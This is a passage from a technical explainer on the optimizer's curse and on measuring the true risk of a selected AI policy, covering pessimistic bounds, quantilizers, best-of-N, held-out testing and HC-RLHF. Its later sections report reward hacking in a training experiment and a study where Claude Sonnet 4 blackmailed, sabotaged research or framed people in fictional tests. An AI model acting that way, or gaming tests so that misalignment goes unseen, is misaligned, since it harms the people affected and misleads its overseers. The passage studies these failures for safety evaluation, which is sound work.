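The cost ratio, L, is how many times worse it is to approve a bad candidate than to reject a good one. A candidate whose estimate is exactly kσ below the limit is e^(2k)/9 times as likely to be good as bad. Raising the margin a little therefore rejects that many good candidates for every bad one it stops, and the best margin is

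k = ½ · ln(9L)

For L = 1, this gives 1.1σ, the same margin as Bayes' rule earlier. It gives 2.3σ for L = 10 and 3.4σ for L = 100. Even very high stakes justify only a moderately larger margin, because beyond 3σ there are almost no bad candidates left to stop. But the calculation depends on knowing that about 90% of candidates are bad, and a company often doesn't know this.

### Learning from fixed data

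Pessimism has a guarantee that needs no prior. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved it for agents that learn from recorded data and cannot collect more. For a single choice, the proof is short. Suppose the true cost of every option is within a margin Γ of its estimate, where Γ can differ between options. Let i be the option with the lowest cautious bound, ĉ + Γ, and let j be the truly best option. Then:

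c(i)
≤ ĉ(i) + Γ(i)
≤ ĉ(j) + Γ(j)
≤ c(j) + 2Γ(j)

The regret is therefore at most 2Γ(j), which depends only on how well the data cover the best option. If the company instead picks the option with the lowest estimate, the same steps give a limit of Γ(i) + Γ(j), and Γ(i) can be huge because the search tends to select badly measured options.

Suppose a company has an established chatbot that gives harmful answers 5% of the time, with 10,000 test answers. It also has 100 experimental chatbots that give harmful answers 10% of the time, with 20 test answers each. About 12 of these will have no harmful answers in testing by luck, so picking the chatbot with the lowest estimated rate doubles the harm. If the company instead calculates upper limits that hold for all 101 chatbots at once with 95% confidence, the limit is 32% for a chatbot with no harmful answers in 20 and about 5.7% for the established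 one, so the company keeps the established chatbot if it chooses the lowest limit.

Now suppose one experimental chatbot is harmful only 1% of the time. The company will reject it too, since 20 answers can't bring its limit below 32%. This is consistent with the theorem, because Γ(j) is now very large. The chatbot would need about 130 harmless answers in a row to be chosen. If more tests are easy to run, the company should run them before it applies the cautious rule. Algorithms that can still collect data often reverse the sign of the margin and favour uncertain options, because trying them reveals how good they are.

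For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and apply the margin to every action's estimated value. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. They also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee. A less cautious method may do better on problems that are not the worst case.

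The margins must be large because they have to hold for every option at once. Suppose 1,000 options are equally harmful, and their estimates have equally noisy, independent, normal errors. A margin of 1.645σ covers any given option 95% of the time. But the option with the lowest estimate is chosen, and that estimate is too low by 3.24σ on average, so adding the margin still leaves its bound about 1.6σ too low. Covering all 1,000 options with 95% confidence takes a margin of about 3.9σ. Shrinkage needs no adjustment for the number of options.

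In the linear setting, the limit on regret scales as d^1.5 · H² / √K, for d features, H steps and K recorded episodes. With ten features and ten steps, and with the unspecified constant and a logarithm set to 1, this limit falls to 10, the highest reward possible, only after 100,000 episodes. Developers use much smaller margins than the theorem requires, such as the half standard deviation in CAL, so the theorem explains why caution can help but doesn't guarantee their results.

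### Protecting every decision at once

Decision analysts have found a similar result for choices based on a sample. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) defines out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that a decision's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. If the prediction is a simple average, this probability stays near one half however large the sample, even for a decision fixed in advance. Picking the option with the lowest predicted cost raises the probability further. With the three equally good options, the chosen one costs more than predicted seven times out of eight.

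Their remedy is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which assumes the worst among all distributions that fit the data reasonably well. If P̂ is the distribution observed in the sample, then:

cautious cost of a decision = highest average cost under any P with KL(P̂‖P) ≤ r

The company picks the decision with the lowest cautious cost. If the random events have m possible outcomes and the sample has T independent observations, the probability of disappointment is at most

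(T + 1)^m · e^(−rT)

This covers the chosen decision no matter how many decisions the company compared. Disappointment is possible only if the true distribution is more than r away from the sample, and that distance doesn't depend on the decision.

For example, suppose a drug harms only people with a certain gene variant, by an amount that depends on the dose, and 50 of 1,000 people tested carry the variant. To keep the probability of disappointment below 5%, r must be about 0.017, and the company must plan for 10% carriers. That plan covers any dose the company chooses, but so would an ordinary 95% upper limit on the share of carriers, which is about 6.3%. The formula is therefore very conservative at this sample size.

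Van Parys and colleagues prove that their rule is the least pessimistic one that gives this protection. If another rule predicts a lower cost for even one possible sample, its disappointment probability must shrink more slowly than e^(−rT) under some distribution. For small r, the protection raises the predicted cost by about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the costs. This increase doesn't shrink as the sample grows unless the company lowers r.

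The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters for rare disasters. If none of the 1,000 people carried the variant, the rule would still use a carrier rate of 1.7%. With the order reversed, as in much earlier work, the rate would be zero because the rule would include only outcomes already in the sample. Neither version protects against distribution shift, since both rely on the sample coming from the population that will take the drug.

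### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

For language models, nobody can calculate a valid bound for every possible response, so researchers use rough measures of uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar a response is to a reward model. They take the reward model's internal representation of the response and train a smaller network to predict it, using ordinary responses. The prediction error is small on responses like those in training and tends to be larger on unusual ones. The method selects the response with the highest

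r̂ − λ · (prediction error)²

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same error with the opposite sign, to reward agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on best-of-N sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the predictor only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows accuracy at N = 512, with accuracy at the best N in parentheses.

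| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points, but a developer who already knew the best N would have gained only 3.3. Pessimism can limit the damage from a bad score, but on the two harder test sets the reward model's scores made the selection worse, and the penalty did better without them.

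The penalty may work partly by favouring answers in the expected format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer without the required final line higher than a short, correct one that had it, while the penalty favoured the correct one. Favouring the expected format helps on mathematics problems but might do little to detect a harmful answer written in a familiar style.

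The prediction error is also not a calibrated bound. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80% with the larger predictors and 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become so good that it also predicts unfamiliar responses well, which makes its error less useful as a warning. They prove that the method beats best-of-N in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that unfamiliar features never affect true quality, which excludes answers that are good because they are unusual.

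Other kinds of caution can also penalize responses that the reward model judges accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to KL penalties and ensembles. The researchers counted a word or word fragment as supported if the reward model's training data made it possible at that point in the response. In comparisons of responses with only supported words, the reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model 75.9% of the time, compared with 58.1% in the other comparisons. Their method therefore gives unsupported words the lowest possible value and leaves the estimates unchanged for a policy that uses only supported ones. It still excludes good responses that the data don't support.

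### Limiting the search itself

A company can also limit harm without estimating uncertainty at all. Suppose it has a trusted policy, π₀, and the new policy π makes no outcome more than B times as likely as π₀ does. If the cost of an outcome is never negative, then

average cost of π = Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ B · Σ π₀(y) · c(y) = B × average cost of π₀

This calculation doesn't use the cost model, so the limit holds even if that model is wrong. If the trusted policy causes harm once in 10,000 responses and B is 10, the new policy causes harm at most once in 1,000.

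Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) apply this idea. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible outputs by their estimated value and picks at random from the best fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest are never picked, so B = 1/q. Among all policies with the same B, this one has the highest average estimated value.

Best-of-N also has a limit, since it makes no response more than N times as likely. Each of the N draws has the original probability of producing that response. In the earlier filter example, drawing ten responses made a harmful result about ten times as likely. For the same limit B, a quantilizer selects more strongly. With B = 10, its average output scores above 95% of the trusted policy's outputs, compared with 91% for best-of-N.

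The real change can be smaller than expected from N alone. If a model gives the same answer every time, best-of-N changes nothing. The formula given earlier for best-of-N's KL divergence is therefore only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*.

A KL limit protects much less against rare disasters, because a policy can make them many times more likely with only a tiny KL divergence, as in the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors.

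Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the spread of a policy also controls the reward model's errors. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the starting policy's responses, and let C be the average, over the new policy's responses, of how many times more likely they have become. Then:

average error on the new policy's responses ≤ ε · √C

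For best-of-N, C is about N/2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the average error can be as large as 0.23 at N = 10 and 0.71 at N = 100. Above N = 200, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows roughly like ε√N.

They instead use a weighting rule that limits how much more likely any response can become, whatever N is. Wachi and colleagues later combined this rule with a safety filter. On GSM8K, accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method did not show this decline. However, Yu and colleagues call the new method too conservative in practice and point out that it seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

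Whether best-of-N is good enough also depends on how one measures success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate, or how often a response beats one from the starting policy. By that measure, well-tuned best-of-N is optimal and earlier alternatives are not, though best-of-N can still exploit errors when N is too large. The win rate is the wrong measure for rare harms because it counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one equally, as one loss each.

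A limit on B restricts good outcomes as much as bad ones. If the trusted policy produces an excellent solution once in a million tries, a policy with B = 10 produces it at most once in 100,000. The limit also has to apply to the whole task, because a policy that can make each action 5% more likely than the trusted policy does can make a sequence of 100 actions about 130 times as likely. And the company must know that the trusted policy does little harm, which is hard to establish for disasters that have never happened.

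### Can caution make later training more dangerous?

One recent experiment appears to show that pessimism in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on recorded preferences, using three settings of a coefficient β that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models. They measured reward hacking by adding up the gap whenever growth in this score exceeded growth in correct answers. The total was 31.1 with the lowest β, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the highest.

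The experiment is weak evidence for a general rule. It had one run for each of three settings, all from one family of models. A perfect ordering of three results would occur by chance one time in six, so the results can't support the reported p-value below 0.05. The second stage also used a stronger penalty for the versions with a higher β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

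The measure itself is a bigger problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtract one from the other. The reward models' scores have no fixed zero, yet adding a constant to every score would change the result. For the lowest β, the gap fell to about minus three million, which suggests that one of the starting values was almost zero. Only positive gaps count as damage, so the negative gap could make the least cautious version look safer than it was.

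The proposed explanation doesn't fit the data well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's responses less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the variety of the responses was almost the same in all three versions, and the most cautious version's responses were the closest to the training data. They state as a theorem that variety falls as β rises, but derive the opposite in the proof. The reward models' scores did differ from one another somewhat more on the cautious versions' responses, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it.

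A cautious first stage may also fail to protect a later one for a simpler reason. The second stage in this experiment measured its distance from the model that the first stage had produced, not from the original model. If the first stage can make an outcome five times as likely and the second can multiply that by 20, the outcome can become 100 times as likely. A more cautious first stage reduces only the first factor. To limit the total, developers have to measure every stage's distance from the same trusted policy.

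## How can the true risk of the chosen policy be measured?

A company can measure the true risk of its chosen policy by running it on new cases and recording the actual harm. These cases must have played no part in choosing the policy, and the harm must not be scored by the cost model that guided the search.

Testing the chosen policy on new cases removes the selection effect, because random errors in the new results can't have influenced which policy the company picked. In the earlier example, the best-looking of three chatbots appeared to give harmful answers 7.5% of the time, although its true rate was 10%. If the company tests that chatbot on 100 new answers, the measured rate will average 10%. A single test can still be off by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

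New cases don't help if the same model scores them. The risk model described earlier, which was badly wrong on one rare kind of answer, would still underestimate the optimized chatbot's harm rate by 25 percentage points after scoring a million new answers. A doctor who read a few dozen of those answers would probably notice the problem.

### Splitting the data

If data are limited, the company can use sample splitting: divide the data in advance, choose a policy with one part and measure it on the other. This works only if nobody uses the second part's outcomes to train models, adjust settings or decide when to stop. Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out that the optimizer may still have information about who is in the test data, as long as it has no access to their treatments or outcomes.

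Splitting the data leaves less of it for choosing a policy. Cross-fitting uses the data more fully by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Each choice must be independent of the half used to measure its risk. The average also describes the risk of the selection method more than that of any single policy. Suppose chatbot X is chosen using one half of the data and is harmful 12% of the time in the other half, while the swap leads to chatbot Y, with a rate of 8%. The cross-fitted estimate is 10%, which may be wrong for both. Dividing the data into ten parts and choosing with nine at a time makes the choices more alike, because any two choices share most of their data.

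### Using records of another policy

Sometimes a company can't try out a new policy and has only records of what happened under an old one. Inverse probability weighting corrects for the difference. If the old policy gave a person's treatment with probability p and the new policy would give it with probability q, that person's outcome gets the weight q/p:

estimated harm of the new policy = average of (q/p) · harm

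A treatment appears in the records with frequency p. Weighting each of its records by q/p changes that to p · (q/p) = q, its frequency under the new policy.

Suppose a clinic gave 1,000 patients one of two drugs by coin toss, and a new policy picks the drug by age. About 500 patients will have received the drug the new policy would pick. Their outcomes get a weight of 2, and the other patients' outcomes get a weight of zero. If 20 of the 500 were harmed, the estimated risk of harm under the new policy is 20 × 2 / 1,000, or 4%.

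The company must know or accurately estimate the probability that the old policy gave each treatment, and the old policy must have had some chance of giving every treatment that the new one uses. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave one drug to patients who looked healthier but didn't record how healthy they looked, that drug will look safer than it is. Weighting alone doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, so a company that compares many policies on the same weighted outcomes and picks the best still needs separate data to measure that policy's risk.

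The estimate gets noisy when the policies differ a lot. If the old policy gave a treatment to one person in 100, each person who received it may count as 100 people. In tasks with many steps, the weights multiply, so ten steps with a weight of 2 each give a total weight of 1,024.

### Planning for the evaluation

Because of this noise, the policy with the highest expected gain may have a gain that nobody can demonstrate. Bastani and colleagues therefore choose policies by two criteria, the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. They prove that beyond a certain point, a policy can increase one only by reducing the other.

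In an example adapted from theirs, two patients would benefit equally from a drug that the old policy gave by coin toss, but one patient's outcome is ten times noisier than the other's. A policy that gives both patients the drug has an expected z-score of 2. The policy with the highest expected z-score always gives the drug to the predictable patient and gives it to the noisy patient with a probability of 50.5%. This halves the expected gain but raises the expected z-score to 10, because the noisy patient's treatment barely changes and therefore adds almost no noise to the comparison with the old policy.

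Bastani and colleagues tried this on data from an experiment in which a pharmacy chain randomly sent patients one of 22 flu vaccine reminders or none. They trained a model on 474,667 patients and used weighting to evaluate policies on another 203,429. When they picked the reminder with the best predicted result for each patient, the model predicted a 20% increase in the vaccination rate, but the measured increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

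| Policy | Overlap with the random assignment | Patients given one fixed option | Measured increase in vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking option for everyone | 4.5% | 100% | 3.5%, not significant |
| Significant at 95% confidence | 7.4% | 47% | About the same |
| Significant at 99% confidence | 36.1% | 0% | About half as much |

An overlap of 4.5% means only about 9,000 test patients had received the option the first policy would have given them. The other two policies choose at random among several options for many or all patients, which raises the overlap. Bastani and colleagues seem to have picked these two policies by their results on the test data, which would bring back some selection bias. The bias is probably small, because neighbouring policies are very similar.

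### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a company checks n randomly chosen answers and finds k harmful ones. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the harm rate U at which a test would find k or fewer harmful answers only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.05

If the test finds no harmful answers, this becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so U ≈ 3/n. The table shows the limits for n = 300.

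| Harmful answers found in 300 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

If the harm is so serious that its rate must stay below 1 in 100,000 answers, the upper limit after 300 harmless answers is 1,000 times too high. The company would need about 300,000 harmless answers in a row, and checking them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours. A chatbot with half the permitted harm rate would still fail this test 78% of the time, because 300,000 of its answers would contain 1.5 harmful ones on average.

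Common safety tests are too small to rule out rare harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. Ruling out a rate of one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts. A model with that rate has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

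The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a language model's responses aren't always independent. Suppose the company collects 300,000 answers by drawing 1,000 for each of 300 questions, and one question in 300 always triggers a harmful answer. The true harm rate is then 333 times the permitted one, but the test has a 37% chance of including no such question.

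Only cases where the failure could have occurred count toward n. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) looks for instructions that help a language model detect attacks and calculates the bound from malicious examples alone. If a test has 10,000 messages but only 50 attacks, catching all 50 shows only that the miss rate is below about 6%.

### A safety test after training

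Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate safety test to the approach of Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts with a trained reward model and cost model and then has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train the language model for high reward while keeping a pessimistic bound on its cost, the average score plus K standard deviations, under the limit.
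3. Have the trained model answer the m safety-test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and calculate an upper limit on the average cost: average score + t · standard deviation / √m.
4. Return the model if this upper limit is within the allowed cost. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The value of t depends on the confidence level and is about 1.3 for 90% confidence. During training, K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of samples in a training batch. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, with B = 64 and m = 4,000, the margin is about 2 points in training and 0.06 points in the final test. Training needs the wider margin partly because it evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, which makes the scores look too good.

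The guarantee holds because HC-RLHF can return a model that is over the limit only if the calculated upper bound on the model's average score is below the true average. At 90% confidence, this happens at most 10% of the time. "No Solution Found" counts as safe, however, so fewer than 90% of the returned models may be within the limit. If every model that training produced were slightly over the limit, nearly 10% could pass, and every returned model would be over it.

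Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a target failure rate of at most 10%. None of the returned models exceeded the limit. By the exact bound, this supports a failure rate below 9.5%, if we treat the trials as independent. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show that the test can reject an unsafe one.

A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and five increasingly strict limits, from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues ran this comparison only once. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

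The main limitation is that the guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not harm. If the language model has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe, the safety test will pass them. The limit on that score is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so its zero point is arbitrary. They also note that the guarantee assumes the mix of prompts is the same in use as in training.

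A company could run the safety test without a cost model by replacing the scores with human verdicts and using the exact binomial bound. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and trains directly on human judgments of preference and safety. It aims to keep every policy run during training safe, including those run only to collect feedback.

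### Reusing a test

HC-RLHF's 10% applies to a single attempt. If a company trains ten models slightly over the limit, and each has a 10% chance of passing its own test, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Repeating attempts until one passes is another form of selection.

The study of language models that rewrite their own instructions shows how the error builds up when every attempt uses the same questions. For the best of K candidates on fresh questions, Hu and Tang derive a formula equivalent to

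average overstatement of the gain = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and e is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each candidate. κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.03 for the four candidates in each round. The candidates also share any error in the current instruction's score, but that error averages zero on fresh questions. If s is 5 points and 16 questions give an e of 8 points, the overstatement is 7.0 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 2 points and the overstatement to 0.8.

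When the questions stay the same, any luck that helped the current instruction win remains in its score, and later winners can add to it. The table shows the current instruction's score minus its accuracy on 600 held-out questions, after subtracting the same difference for the starting instruction.

| Questions used for selection | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.6 points |
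| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

The growth slows, possibly because a lucky score is hard to beat. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". It makes the loop more conservative, but the loop may also reject real improvements and keep an instruction that it chose partly by luck.

These figures come from a pre-registered study with eight runs in each of four settings. In one setting, where a model sorted messages from bank customers, its score on 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Using more selection questions sometimes improved the results as well as the forecast. In sorting questions by topic, the smaller model's true gain was 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and 24.2 points with 256. On school mathematics there was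 no clear improvement.

Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules than accepting any rewrite that scores higher. One chose the best candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, its final accuracy was 1.6 points below that of the simple rule, a difference within the margin of error. A Bayesian rule with a prior from earlier runs ended 2.1 points below the simple rule. A standard significance test missed most of the possible gain on the question-sorting task, because 16 questions rarely provide enough evidence to accept even a good rewrite. Hu and Tang therefore don't recommend any of these rules as a general remedy.

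Instead, they recommend reporting a score on held-out questions with its standard error. The table compares ways of estimating the total gain after 19 rounds with 16 selection questions. The true gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection questions | 10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The same score after shrinkage | 0.7 points | 10.7 points |
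| 16 new questions | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| 64 new questions | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 128 new questions | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

Shrinkage removed most of the bias on average but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings, because it can't correct the error that all candidates share. Testing both the first and the current instruction on 64 new questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses. This test removes the bias, but its remaining error is almost as large as the average gain. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

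When researchers can't collect new test questions, they can at least check whether the best-scoring option gained more than luck would explain. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments by their accuracy on the group of comments where each did worst. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points. To see how large a gain luck alone would produce, they resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that its average gain was about zero, and recorded the largest gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt's 1.9-point gain is no evidence of an improvement. The best gain did pass this check on another task, detecting contradictions between sentences.

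### Training on cases like the test

A test can also stop being informative when developers train a model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic with the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, then trained it on several sets of examples.

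| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on situations like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The model trained on the advice examples, which differed much more from the test, did best in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

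The problem here is a gap between what the test measures and what the developers care about. This gap is the term m(π) in the earlier breakdown of errors, not the optimizer's curse in the strict sense. The model really did behave better in this kind of situation, so testing it in new situations of the same kind would probably confirm the low rate. Neither sample splitting nor an exact binomial bound would close the gap.

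Selection could still cause a similar problem. If a company trained 20 models and kept the one with the best test result, it would favour models that behave well mainly in situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but they describe their usual process as trying solutions to find ones that carry over to a held-out test. Each time they use that test to keep or reject a solution, the test becomes less independent of the models it measures, and eventually they will need a new test.
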